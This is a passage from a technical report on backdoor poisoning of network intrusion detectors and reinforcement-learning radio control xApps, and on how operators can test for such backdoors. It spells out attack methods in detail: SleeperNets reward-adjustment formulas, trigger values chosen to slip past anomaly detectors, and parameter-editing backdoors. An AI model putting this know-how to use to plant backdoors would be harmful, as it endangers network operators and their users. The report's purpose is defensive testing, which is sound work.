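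Activation clustering, which groups samples by the network's internal responses, did not separate the triggered attacks from harmless traffic. The score for how clearly the groups differ was higher with three groups (0.73) than with two (0.62), and with two groups, both contained triggered attacks. But Chathoth and Lee ran the method on attacks that the trained model had let through, so the test does not measure how well it would find harmless flows that carry the trigger, which are what an operator checking training data would look for.

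The smallest poisoning rates come from Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026). In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, they poisoned a five-layer detector trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features per flow. They say that poisoning 0.001% of the training data implants an effective backdoor, but in their results for password-guessing attacks, the success rate at that level is only 28%. It rises to 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%, or five flows in 100,000. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97% in their tests with two-feature triggers. Features that measure the time between packets made the strongest triggers, while packet rates needed more poisoned data. They do not state whether the poisoned flows kept their true labels, so their figures are hard to compare with the clean-label results.

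### What a limit on each source can stop

One simple defence is to limit how much of the training data any source may supply. The minimum number of sources an attacker needs is

sources needed = share of data the attack requires ÷ maximum share per source, rounded up

If each source is limited to 0.1% of the training flows, an attacker needs at least ten sources to poison 1% of them. The table applies the same limit to the published results.

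| Attack | Training data poisoned | Attack success rate | Sources needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelter and colleagues, password guessing | 0.005% | 100% | 1 |
| Severi and colleagues, traffic statistics | 0.1% | up to 70% | 1 |
| Severi and colleagues, traffic statistics | 1% | 95% | 10 |
| Chathoth and Lee | 2% | 39–98% | 20 |
| Jang and colleagues, status flag | 5% | 87–99.5% | 50 |
| Severi and colleagues, autoencoder features | 10% | 63% | 100 |

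The limit would make several of these attacks much harder but would not stop the first two. With 10 million training flows, it allows each source to supply 10,000, and the attack by Spelter and colleagues needs only 500. To force that attacker to use ten sources, the operator would have to limit each source to 50 flows. Filling the training set would then take at least 200,000 sources. A large mobile operator might have that many, but a factory would not.

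The ten sources must also be ten different parties. If the limit applies to network addresses, an attacker with a small botnet already has enough addresses to get around it. Limits per subscriber, site or data supplier are harder to get around, but they don't stop a supplier who assembles the whole dataset or trains the model, as in TrojanFlow.

The operator should apply the limit to the final training set, and to each class separately. Suppose 2% of the 10 million flows are malicious. A source that supplied 10,000 of those would be within the overall limit but would account for 5% of the malicious class. If the operator then discarded most of the harmless flows to balance the classes, the same source could account for 2.5% of the whole set. The operator should also apply the limit to the rows used as model input. With 30-second summaries, a machine that makes a thousand connections to one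 port may contribute a single row.

A limit of 0.1% is arbitrary. The operator can choose its own limit by poisoning a laboratory model with data from a single source and finding the largest share at which the attack still fails. A better attack might still succeed with a smaller share.

### Running the test on a laboratory copy

The laboratory copy needs the same feature extraction, model and training settings as the live detector, and must not be connected to it. Before poisoning any data, the tester splits the recorded traffic by date, using the earlier weeks for training and the later ones for testing. The tester also keeps some machines' traffic out of the training data to see whether the trigger works on devices the model has never seen.

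The tester then trains a clean version and several poisoned ones. Sensible poisoning rates range from well below the per-source limit to about 5%. At each rate, one version should have false labels and another only true ones, since these represent different attackers. As in the search for slow inputs, the trigger should consist of real packets, not edited rows of features. Spelter's results suggest trying a timing pattern first, and Chathoth and Lee's suggest packet sizes.

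Training runs differ by chance, so each version needs to be trained several times. Severi and colleagues used five runs and found that the attack's success rates tended to fall into two clusters, one high and one low. An average can hide this split. An attack that succeeds 95% of the time in half the runs and 5% of the time in the rest averages 50%, even though no run has a success rate near 50%.

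Each model should classify the same malicious flows with and without the trigger. Hypothetical results for 1,000 flows might look like this:

| | Missed without the trigger | Missed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 20 | 60 |
| Poisoned model | 22 | 700 |

The attack success rate on the poisoned model is 70%. The trigger causes 678 extra misses on that model, but it also causes 40 on the clean model because it makes flows look more harmless. The learned rule therefore accounts for 638 of the missed flows, or about 64 percentage points. The NSL-KDD study lacks this comparison. The tester should also compare both models' false-alarm rates on harmless traffic.

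The number of triggered flows limits the precision of the result. With 200 flows, as in most of Severi and colleagues' tests, a measured rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 80, which they used for their smallest dataset, the margin is about 10 points.

Next, the tester repeats the experiment with other feature extractors. The autoencoder result suggests that changing the features can protect a detector more than changing the model. However, Chathoth and Lee's attack worked on all four feature sets they tried, and worked best on packet sizes. If the attack appears to fail with one extractor, the tester should redesign the trigger for that extractor before relying on the result, because the first trigger may have suited only the old features.

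The tester should also run the operator's planned backdoor detector on both the clean and poisoned models. A detector that flags both models or neither is of no use.

These tests measure how easily someone could plant a backdoor through the training data. They cannot show whether a supplier's model already contains one, because the tester does not know what trigger to try. For that case, Spelter and colleagues propose a program that changes one feature at a time in many malicious flows and records the smallest change that makes the detector classify most of them as harmless. The program repeats this on a baseline model of the same design, trained on a small set of trusted data, and ranks the features by how much the results differ between the two models.

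The baseline is essential because untampered detectors are also very sensitive to some features. When the researchers poisoned the rate of returning packets, a search of the poisoned model alone ranked that feature 21st, while the comparison with the baseline ranked it first. The comparison also ranked flow duration first when that was the trigger, but it ranked the total time between returning packets second, behind an unpoisoned feature. An investigator would therefore have to check several of the top features.

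The search changes one feature at a time, so it may miss a trigger that depends on a combination of features, and it seems poorly suited to triggers that differ from flow to flow. It can also find changes that no real packet could produce. A suspicious feature is a reason to generate traffic with that property and repeat the four-way comparison, using the baseline as the clean model.

### Whether the results would hold on a live network

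The datasets are old and come mostly from laboratories. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset from a simulated military network. The application recordings in TrojanFlow date from 2016, and even the study by Spelter and colleagues relies on traffic from 2018. A model will learn a consistent pattern whatever the age of the traffic, but the poisoning rates are less likely to carry over. In a laboratory dataset, one tool may produce thousands of nearly identical attack flows, and a few poisoned copies may be enough to change how the model classifies all of them. Traffic from many tools and networks might require more.

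Randomly dividing the data makes this worse, because nearly identical flows end up in both the training and test sets. TrojanFlow is an extreme case. Ning, Xin and Wu cut 10,000 samples of 256 packets each from about 200,000 packets, so each packet appears in about 13 samples on average, unless many samples were mostly padding. They then divided the samples into four parts for training and testing. Many test samples must have overlapped with training samples, which may have inflated both the accuracy and the attack success rate. Severi and colleagues avoided this on CTU-13 by testing on a separate recording period, which is one reason to give their results more weight.

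Most of the attackers also know which features the detector uses. That is plausible if the feature extractor is public, like the one Chathoth and Lee tested, but less so if it is the operator's own. Keeping the features secret is a weak defence, though, if staff, suppliers and former employees know them. The attackers are also assumed to have similar traffic, which is easier to get, at least for a subscriber or an intruder on the same network.

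A live network can also alter the trigger. Spelter and colleagues found that timing features make the best triggers, but delays along the route change the gaps between packets before the detector measures them. If a trigger depends on a gap of 50 milliseconds and the model accepts 48 to 52, variations of 10 milliseconds will often break it. Tunnels that add a header or pad packets can also break triggers based on packet size. The tester can check whether a trigger survives by sending the triggered traffic through a link emulator that adds realistic delay and loss before the detector reads it.

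Evidence on whether a trigger survives retraining is mixed. Ning, Xin and Wu trained their poisoned classifiers further on 10% of the clean training data. In the version that reads packet contents, the success rate of the per-flow triggers fell by 5%, while the rates for the two fixed triggers fell by 58.6% and 66.9%. Routine retraining may therefore remove a crude backdoor but leave a sophisticated one in place. However, the additional training used the same old recordings rather than newer traffic.

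Some detectors keep a sample of old flows and mix it into every update so that the model does not forget earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) poisoned such a sample for a detector trained in four rounds on CICIDS2017, another public dataset, so that each update taught the model the trigger again. In most settings, 95% to 100% of triggered attacks went undetected, while overall accuracy stayed above 97%.

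Accuracy was a poor warning sign because about 77% of the flows were harmless. The average F1 score across all classes, which gives rare attacks the same weight as harmless traffic, fell from 0.996 to 0.968 with the smallest store and to 0.893 with the largest. An operator who watched that score would have had a reason to investigate.

The experiment probably favours the attacker, though, because new harmless traffic appeared only in the first round. In later rounds, the model's only examples of harmless traffic came from the poisoned store. Ariffin and colleagues call this arrangement unrealistic and propose including new harmless traffic in every round, but they did not repeat the attack with that change. Fresh harmless traffic might weaken the trigger, or it might make no difference if none of it contains the pattern.

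When an operator retrains a detector from scratch, whether a backdoor survives depends mostly on how long the operator keeps training data. If the training set covers the past 90 days, flows poisoned on a single day drop out after 90 days, and the attacker has to keep supplying new ones. If the operator keeps everything, the poisoned flows remain, although their share shrinks as the dataset grows. A tester can reproduce either policy in the laboratory by retraining the poisoned copy on each successive month of traffic, and can measure the attack success rate each time.

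## Testing a learned control application for a backdoor

A control policy learns from rewards instead of labels, so an attacker planting a backdoor has to corrupt the rewards as well as the observations. With the allocation xApp, the attacker could add the trigger to some of the training observations and, in those cases, raise the reward for giving one group of users almost no capacity. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose that allocation whenever the trigger appears. Checking labels can catch the cruder attacks on traffic classifiers, but it doesn't help here because the training data has no labels.

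The harm also accumulates over many actions, because each division of the radio blocks changes the queues that later divisions have to serve. In a detector, by contrast, missing one flow doesn't affect how the next is classified. Suppose a group of users needs 4 megabits per second and can normally get 5. If a trigger cuts the group to 0.5 megabits per second for 10 seconds, 35 megabits of traffic pile up, and clearing them with the spare 1 megabit per second takes another 35 seconds. The attack success rate leaves out those 35 seconds, so a tester also has to measure the users' service.

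### Fixed and adjusted rewards

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in game-playing policies by poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training states. At each poisoned step, the attacker adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the reward with a fixed value:

r = +c if the policy takes the target action, −c if it takes any other

They set c to 1. Their weak attacker changes only observations and rewards, while their strong attacker can also override the policy's actions during training.

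In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that fixed rewards can fail however large c is. The target action earns 2c more than any other at the poisoned step, but training still steers the policy away from it if it loses more than 2c in discounted later rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ (a number below 1) for each step of delay. Raising c does not always help, because the later rewards may include more bonuses of the same size. Fixed rewards can also spoil the policy's ordinary behaviour. In one of the proofs, the policy learns to take a slow route instead of a fast one because the slow route passes through more poisoned states and so collects more bonuses.

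Their own attack, SleeperNets, waits until a training episode is over and then adjusts the rewards in the record before the policy learns from it. In its ideal form, it uses two formulas:

reward at a triggered step = b − γ × V(next state)

reward at the step before = r − γ × V(triggered state) + γ × V(same state without the trigger)

Here b is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, r is the original reward, and V is the policy's expected total discounted reward from a state onwards.

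For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the state after the triggered step be worth 10. The target action then gets a reward of 1 − 9 = −8, and any other action gets −9. Adding the discounted future value (0.9 × 10 = 9) gives totals of 1 and 0, so the target action is better whatever happens afterwards. The second formula keeps the change from affecting the rest of the policy. Suppose the step before the trigger had a reward of 2, and the next state is worth 11 without the trigger and 1 with it. The adjusted reward is 2 − 0.9 + 9.9 = 11. Adding the discounted value of the triggered state (0.9) gives 11.9, which is what the step would have been worth without the attack (2 + 0.9 × 11).

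The attacker does not know V, so SleeperNets estimates it from the rewards in the rest of the episode and therefore has to wait for the episode to end. The practical version also uses +c and −c for b and puts an adjustable weight on the correction for future rewards.

In six simulated tasks, including driving, trading and video games, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time, and the poisoned policies earned at least 96.5% as much reward as untampered ones when no trigger was present. A version of TrojDRL that could change only observations and rewards succeeded between 57.2% and 99.8% of the time.

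The adjusted rewards can stand out. In the example, one reward is −8 while ordinary rewards are around 2, and Rathbun and colleagues concede that a developer could scan for such outliers. The allocation xApp's reward always lies between 0 and 3 if no group gets more than it requests, so its developer could reject anything outside that range. That would not stop every attack, because Q-Incept, the attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025), works with rewards inside the natural range.

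### MalO-RAN

Lacava and colleagues built a framework called MalO-RAN to test both attacks on the allocation xApp, using the 73 hours of emulated network data and 21 possible divisions of the blocks. The target action was the division that gives the broadband users 3 blocks, the fewest any group can receive. These users lose the most from it because they have the highest demand.

The researchers tried two triggers. The first sets the number of connected users to 19 and the power headroom (how much more transmitting power a phone reports having available) to 15. Both values are within the normal range, and the researchers chose them to get past anomaly detectors. The second sets the amount of waiting data, the throughput and the packet count to −1, −2 and −3. These values are impossible, and the researchers expected any check to detect them.

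The poisoning budget is the share of training observations that the attacker alters. The table gives the mean attack success rate over three sizes of reward change (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5).

| Poisoning budget | TrojDRL, first trigger | TrojDRL, second trigger | SleeperNets, first trigger | SleeperNets, second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
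| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

A policy that picked one of the 21 divisions at random would choose the target 4.8% of the time. Every TrojDRL result is below that, so the attack evidently failed to teach the rule. Lacava and colleagues attribute this to its fixed rewards, which cannot adapt to different states, and add that poisoning is harder with 21 actions than in simpler settings with five.

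The size of the reward change, described as an offset, may also have mattered. In the earlier example of requests for 45, 6 and 5 blocks, giving the first group 39 earned 2.87, while giving it 3 would earn 2.07. Lowering the first reward and raising the second by 0.1 would change them to 2.77 and 2.17, so the policy would still learn to prefer the fair division. An offset of 0.5 would reverse the order, to 2.37 and 2.57. But TrojDRL's success rate stayed close to zero at every setting, so a small offset cannot be the whole explanation.

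The collapse of SleeperNets at a budget of 0.25 is harder to explain. The researchers offer two possibilities. With a quarter of the observations altered, the trigger values may no longer fit the rewards statistically, and the model may learn to ignore them. Alternatively, the altered rewards may dominate training so much that the policy always takes the target action, with or without the trigger, which would make it too poor to deploy. In that case the attack program stops intervening, which the researchers say leads to fewer attacks and a lower success rate.

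The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the usual measure of success. Rathbun and colleagues add the trigger to every observation in an ordinary episode and calculate how often the policy chooses the target action. A policy that always takes the target action would score 100% on that measure, not 1%. The explanation can hold only if the MalO-RAN figures count something else, such as successful interventions during training. Until this is settled, a tester should not assume that heavy poisoning makes the attack fail. Recording how often the policy takes the target action without the trigger would distinguish the two explanations.

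### Starving a live connection

Lacava and colleagues then installed a poisoned xApp on a near-real-time controller connected to a base station on the Colosseum emulator. They used SleeperNets with a budget of 0.1, a reward change of 0.1 and the first trigger. One phone in the broadband group was downloading data.

About 21 seconds into the run, they switched on the trigger. The phone's allocation fell from about 30 blocks to 3, and its throughput fell by 87% on average. The queue of data waiting for the phone shrank by about half because the download used TCP, which sends more slowly when the network delivers less. An operator watching only the queue might therefore conclude that demand had dropped. The allocation occasionally jumped back up because about 9% of the triggered inputs did not produce the target action.

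This is good evidence that a backdoor learned from recorded data can work in a running control loop, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a busy cell. With only one phone, there was no other user to benefit from the freed blocks and no competing traffic to disturb the attack. The researchers also trained the model themselves with full access to it, as a dishonest xApp vendor could. Someone who slips bad records into a public dataset would lack that access, and the researchers left this weaker attacker for later work.

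The first trigger is also easier to detect than its description suggests. In the clean data, the number of users takes every value from 1 to 20 except 19, and the power headroom is always 0 or 31. A range check on each indicator would miss the trigger, but a check against values seen in the clean data would flag both its user count and its power headroom. In the live test, the false report gave 19 connected users when there was only one phone, so comparing the report with the base station's own list of connections would also have exposed it.

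The same gap in the data may have made the backdoor easier to learn. Clean observations never contain the trigger, so no unpoisoned reward contradicts the planted rule. The SleeperNets proofs assume this, although Rathbun and colleagues say that the attack can still work if the trigger is merely rare. Both triggers consist of values that never occur in clean data, so their similar results do not show that knowledge of radio networks is useless to an attacker. A more demanding experiment would use a trigger made of common values that seldom occur together.

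### Attacks that need less access

SleeperNets and TrojDRL both require access to the training process. Later attacks on reinforcement learning get by with control over a single supplied part.

In *Fox in the Henhouse* by Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), the attacker supplies only a ready-made agent that the developer uses as a training partner. In a game, this agent normally plays to win, but occasionally it makes a fixed series of moves, the trigger. If the victim responds with the moves the attacker wants, the agent starts losing on purpose. The developer's own program then rewards the victim for winning, which teaches it to respond to the trigger with those moves. With triggers in 3% of the training experience, over 90% of triggered actions succeeded, and the victim's average return fell by more than 80%.

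Radio networks could be vulnerable in a similar way if a developer trains an xApp in a simulator with supplied user models. A user model could request fewer blocks after the xApp chooses the target division. The allocation reward depends on the share of its request that each group gets, so a smaller request raises the reward without any change to the reward program. This is an inference from the reward formula, and the experiments by Liu, Cullen and colleagues did not involve networks.

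*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents two more attacks. One, TrojanentRL, is hidden in the rollout buffer, the part of the training software that stores observations, actions and rewards until the policy learns from them. The compromised buffer recognises the trigger and alters the stored data. If the developer discards the policy and trains a new one with the same buffer, the new policy gets the backdoor too. The researchers conclude that the attack withstands every defence based on retraining, but this is true only if the defender reuses the compromised software. Training with a trusted copy of the buffer would remove the cause.

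InfrectroRL needs no training or data at all, only the finished parameters. It turns one unit in each layer of the neural network into a switch. The first switch ignores every input outside the trigger, and an ordinary input can activate it only if

Σ |wₙ × (sₙ − Δₙ)| < λ

where sₙ is the value of input n, Δₙ is the trigger's value for it, wₙ is the switch's weight on that input and λ is a margin set by the attacker. The sum covers only the inputs that make up the trigger. With a small λ and large weights, the input has to match the trigger almost exactly. The later switches amplify the signal until the target action drowns out the others.

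In six Atari games, InfrectroRL's success rate was at least 99.25%, and without the trigger the altered policies kept between 85% and 100% of normal performance. TrojanentRL's success rates ranged from 23% to 100%. Two defences tested in three of the games, SHINE and BIRD, both restored policies that TrojDRL had poisoned, but neither restored those altered by InfrectroRL. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, policies cleaned with SHINE averaged 20.9 after a TrojDRL attack and −20.4 after InfrectroRL.

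| Attack | What the attacker changes | Tested on network control |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards during training | Yes, success below 1% in MalO-RAN |
| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards after each episode | Yes, success up to 92% in MalO-RAN |
| Supply-chain backdoor | The behaviour of a supplied training partner | No, games |
| TrojanentRL | The software that stores training data | No, games |
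| InfrectroRL | The finished parameters | No, games |

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) also adapted TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept to recorded Colosseum data, but for a policy with only two actions, normal and harmful. For an operator that buys finished xApps, the most important missing experiment is a test of InfrectroRL on a network policy, because anyone who handles the file between the developer and the operator could mount that attack. The allocation policy has only 64 units in each hidden layer, far fewer than a typical image-processing network, so turning one of them into a switch for the backdoor might reduce its normal performance more.

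None of these studies attacks a language model that configures a network. A trigger for such a model could be a device name or a phrase in a log, and the harmful action could be a valid command issued in the wrong situation. Tests that vary only numerical indicators would not find such a trigger.

### An acceptance test for a bought xApp

Operators often receive an xApp as a sealed program, so the acceptance test has to work from inputs and outputs alone. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, treat the problem as a search for the sequence of inputs that does the most harm in a simulator:

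harm = −(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the policy's rewards at successive steps. Their program builds a tree of possible sequences, tries some of them, and spends more trials on branches that look harmful while still exploring regions it has not visited. It then replays each candidate to see whether the harm recurs. In simulated O-RAN scenarios with stealthy triggers, the program raised the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. The new rate must therefore have been above 61.4%, and the old one below 38.6%.

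The search covers triggers that unfold over several steps, which older defences that run without retraining mostly do not cover. Such a trigger could be dangerous in a radio network because an attacker might not need to falsify anything. A few phones could send bursts of traffic at set intervals, and every report about those bursts would be true.

Low reward does not prove that a policy has a backdoor, however. An untampered policy can also perform badly on inputs it never saw in training. The acceptance test therefore needs a reference policy for comparison, as the search for triggers in intrusion detectors did. A workable procedure would be:

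1. Install the exact version that will run live in a test cell or connect it to a simulator. Calculate the rewards and each group's throughput with the operator's own software.
2. Train several reference policies for the same task on trusted data. If that costs too much, use a simple rule that divides the blocks in proportion to requests.
3. Run the xApp and the references on ordinary traffic, including the busiest hour, and record how often each takes every available action.
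4. Try the lowest and highest value of each indicator, values within its range that are missing from the operator's records, and impossible values. Start with one indicator at a time, then try pairs and triples.
5. Run a search for harmful sequences, first with the traffic that phones can generate and then with false reports.
6. Replay each suspicious input from several starting conditions, with and without the suspected trigger, on the xApp and on the references.
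7. Plant known backdoors in a laboratory policy and check that steps 4 to 6 find them.

If the xApp repeatedly starves a group of users on some input and the references do not, the operator should withhold acceptance until the supplier explains why. The cause may be accidental, such as a fault in how the xApp handles missing data, but it would still need fixing. The tester should also record how long service takes to recover after the input returns to normal.

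The last step matters because a poor search may miss a backdoor that exists. Lacava and colleagues have published MalO-RAN, which a tester can use to produce poisoned policies with known triggers. Some of these triggers should consist of ordinary values, or the test will only show that the search can find easy triggers.

Step 4 is practical for triggers that use only two or three indicators. With ten indicators and 20 test values for each, there are 18,000 combinations of two indicators and 960,000 of three. If the xApp reads four reports a second, testing the pairs takes 75 minutes and the triples a little under three days. Combinations of four would take over three months. The choice of test values also matters, because a tester who tried only round numbers of users would miss the value 19.

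InfrectroRL's method for choosing the trigger always sets each value to the lower or upper limit of that input's range, because these values activate the switch most strongly. A tester can therefore also try every combination of the lowest, highest and an ordinary value for each of the ten indicators, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations and takes about four hours. This check becomes impractical if the xApp reads a long history of reports, since every past value is then a separate input. An attacker who knows about the check can also choose less effective values to evade it.

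### Why ordinary inputs cannot rule out a rare trigger

A supplier may offer a long trial on normal traffic as proof that an xApp is safe. If n independent inputs produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that failures occur in fewer than about 3/n of such inputs. A week of reports at four a second gives 2.4 million inputs, so a trial of that length with no failures would put the upper limit at about 1.2 failures per million inputs.

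This limit applies only to traffic like that in the trial. The attacker chooses when to send the trigger and prefers one that ordinary traffic does not contain. The MalO-RAN dataset has about 35.5 million observations, and none has 19 users or a power headroom of 15. A tester could replay all of them to the poisoned xApp without ever presenting the trigger.

Random artificial inputs do better, but only against small triggers. Suppose each indicator has 100 distinguishable values and the trigger requires exact values of three. One random input in a million contains the trigger, so the tester needs about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of trying it. At 1,000 inputs a second, that takes 50 minutes. The same test takes nearly a year if the trigger requires five exact values, and 95 years if it requires three exact values in each of two consecutive reports.

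Learned triggers may be easier to find than this calculation implies, because a network trained to respond to 19 users may also respond to 18 or 20. If so, a guided search can follow small signs of harm towards the full trigger. InfrectroRL's switch can remove those signs because it stays off until the input almost matches, so a near miss gives the search no more guidance than any other input. A tester who could read the parameters could look for a more definite sign, a first-layer unit whose weights are zero for all but a few inputs.

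## Checking training data, models and shared updates before deployment

Testing a model through its inputs and outputs finds only the backdoor triggers that the tester thinks to try. An operator that also has the training data or model parameters can check them for traces of a backdoor. Most methods for doing this come from image recognition and rely on properties that network traffic may not have.

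### Two groups under one label

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the observation that a poisoned network gives ordinary and triggered samples the same label for different reasons. The difference should be visible in the activations of its last hidden layer. Their method, activation clustering, has five steps:

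1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the samples by label and reduce each sample's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each label's samples into two clusters with k-means, a program that places two centres so that the samples lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster consists of poisoned samples.

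The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer three ways to decide whether a class is poisoned. One is to compare the sizes of its two clusters. Their clean classes often split nearly in half and at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poisoned samples usually split 85 to 15. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. They suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but their poisoned class of warning signs scored 0.09, the same as the clean version.

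The most reliable way to check a suspect cluster was to retrain the network without it and then have the network classify the removed samples. The retrained network mostly gives ordinary samples the label they already had, but it assigns mislabelled samples to the class they came from. In a test on film reviews, the attacker added a made-up word to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The retrained network classified 95% of the suspect cluster as positive.

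Activation clustering found nearly every poisoned sample in the handwritten-digit tests and all of them in the tests on road signs and film reviews. However, the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the target class each time. The backdoors in traffic classifiers described earlier needed 1% of the training data or much less, and k-means is poor at isolating such small groups. Separating two groups of n₁ and n₂ samples whose centres are a distance d apart reduces the total squared distance to the centres by

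n₁ × n₂ × d² / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose the harmless class contains 60,000 web flows, 39,900 name lookups and 100 poisoned flows, and that the lookups lie a distance d from the web flows. Separating the web flows from the rest reduces the total squared distance that k-means minimizes by about 24,000 d². Separating the poisoned flows reduces it by only about 100 times their squared distance from the rest. The poisoned flows would have to lie more than 15d from the rest for k-means to isolate them.

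Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested the method on a class with natural subgroups, made by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9, and it still found almost every poisoned sample. They explain that the network never had to tell a 7 from a 9, so its last layer hardly separated them. The same might be true of a detector that only has to classify web flows and lookups as harmless. But the result may not carry over, because flows of different protocols differ in many features at once and the merged-digit tests used a large share of poisoned samples. An operator can reduce the problem by clustering each protocol separately and allowing more than two clusters.

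Clean-label poisoning weakens the retraining test because the poisoned flows are harmless, so the retrained detector may give them their original label. If the trigger comes from malicious traffic, the detector may label the flows malicious and so expose them. It may also label legitimate but rare traffic, such as a nightly backup, as malicious once all examples of it have been removed.

Other results are less favourable, even for images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that silhouette scores for clean sets overlapped with those for sets containing triggered images, and that many clean sets scored higher. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) says that clean and triggered samples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. The method also missed Chathoth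 and Lee's triggered attacks in network traffic.

### Ranking the samples instead

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use similar activations but give each sample a score. For each label, a program calculates the average activations and finds v, the direction in which the samples differ most from that average. The score of sample i is

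score = ((activations of i − average) · v)²

The operator removes the highest-scoring samples and retrains the network from scratch. It has to guess the maximum number of poisoned samples, and it removes 1.5 times that many.

The method works because a group of samples far from the average pulls v towards itself. Tran and colleagues prove that this is enough to separate the groups if

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

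where ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. For a share of 10%, the averages must be 7.7σ apart. For 1%, they must be 24σ apart, and for 0.005%, 346σ. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so smaller gaps may do in practice, but a small poisoned share clearly makes the task harder.

In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. One round of filtering removed all or nearly all of them in most runs. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class.

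The program did much worse against an attack whose poisoned images carry no visible trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports tests in which the program was told which class contained the poison and could select 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests and about half of them in one.

In network traffic, a few very large or long flows may account for most of the variation in a class. The program would then discard legitimate flows, such as backups, and keep the poisoned ones. It also removes the same number of flows from every class. For example, if there are 980,000 harmless flows and 20,000 malicious ones, and the estimate is that at most 10,000 are poisoned, the program would remove 15,000 flows from each class, including three quarters of the malicious examples. An operator should set a separate limit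 for each class and inspect the flows before deleting them.

### The smallest change that reaches every class

A supplier may deliver a model's parameters without its training data. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searches such a model directly for a trigger. A backdoor gives inputs an easier way into the target class, so moving all inputs into that class should take a smaller change than moving them into any other.

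The search assigns each part of the input a mask value m between 0 and 1 and a replacement value Δ, and changes the input x to

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

For one class at a time, it looks for the smallest total mask that sends more than 99% of clean inputs to that class. It then compares the classes' mask sizes using an anomaly index:

index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

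A class with an index above 2 and an unusually small mask is suspect. In six poisoned image models with between 10 and 2,622 classes, the index was always above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. Two of the poisoned models also had false alarms, including 23 among the 1,283 classes of one model.

The comparison requires several classes, most of them clean, and many intrusion detectors have only two. Suppose the mask sizes are 2 for harmless and 10 for malicious. The median is 6 and both sizes differ from it by 4, so the index is 4 / (1.4826 × 4) = 0.67. Any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same result, so this rule can never flag a backdoor in a two-class detector. Instead, the operator has to compare the mask size with that of a trusted model of the same design.

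The formula also works poorly for flow features. A half-strength mask on a pixel blends two colours, but on the protocol field, where 6 stands for TCP and 17 for UDP, it produces 11.5, which doesn't correspond to any protocol. The mask also gives a change of protocol the same size as a change of one packet. As in an evasion test, the tester must limit the search to changes that real packets can produce.

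The search also relies on the trigger working on inputs from every class. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes a backdoor that works only on inputs from one class. For that backdoor, Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0, 1 and 2 as targets, but the true target was 7. A network attacker might likewise want to hide only password guessing, so the tester should repeat the search for each type of attack. The search is also known to have trouble with triggers that differ from flow to flow, like TrojanFlow's.

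The maintainers of the published code for *Neural Cleanse* warn that incorrect configuration has led to poor detection, so this method also needs the trial on a planted backdoor recommended earlier.

### Removing neurons that clean data do not use

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, consider a customer who outsources training but keeps some clean data. The customer runs this data through the model, measures each neuron's average activation in a late layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The first removals have no effect. The next remove neurons that only the trigger activates, and later ones begin to reduce accuracy on clean data.

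The customer cannot tell when the backdoor is gone, so it keeps removing neurons from a layer until accuracy on clean data has fallen by a chosen amount. With that drop limited to 4%, removing neurons cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs. The success rate fell sharply only after the customer had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

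An attacker who expects pruning can train the model to use the same neurons for clean and triggered inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built such an attack, so they added a second step, fine-tuning, in which the customer trains the pruned model a little further on clean data. This combination, called fine-pruning, reduced the success rate of some backdoors to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4%. But Wang and colleagues found that it quickly damaged the performance of one of their road-sign models.

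### The same defences on intrusion detectors

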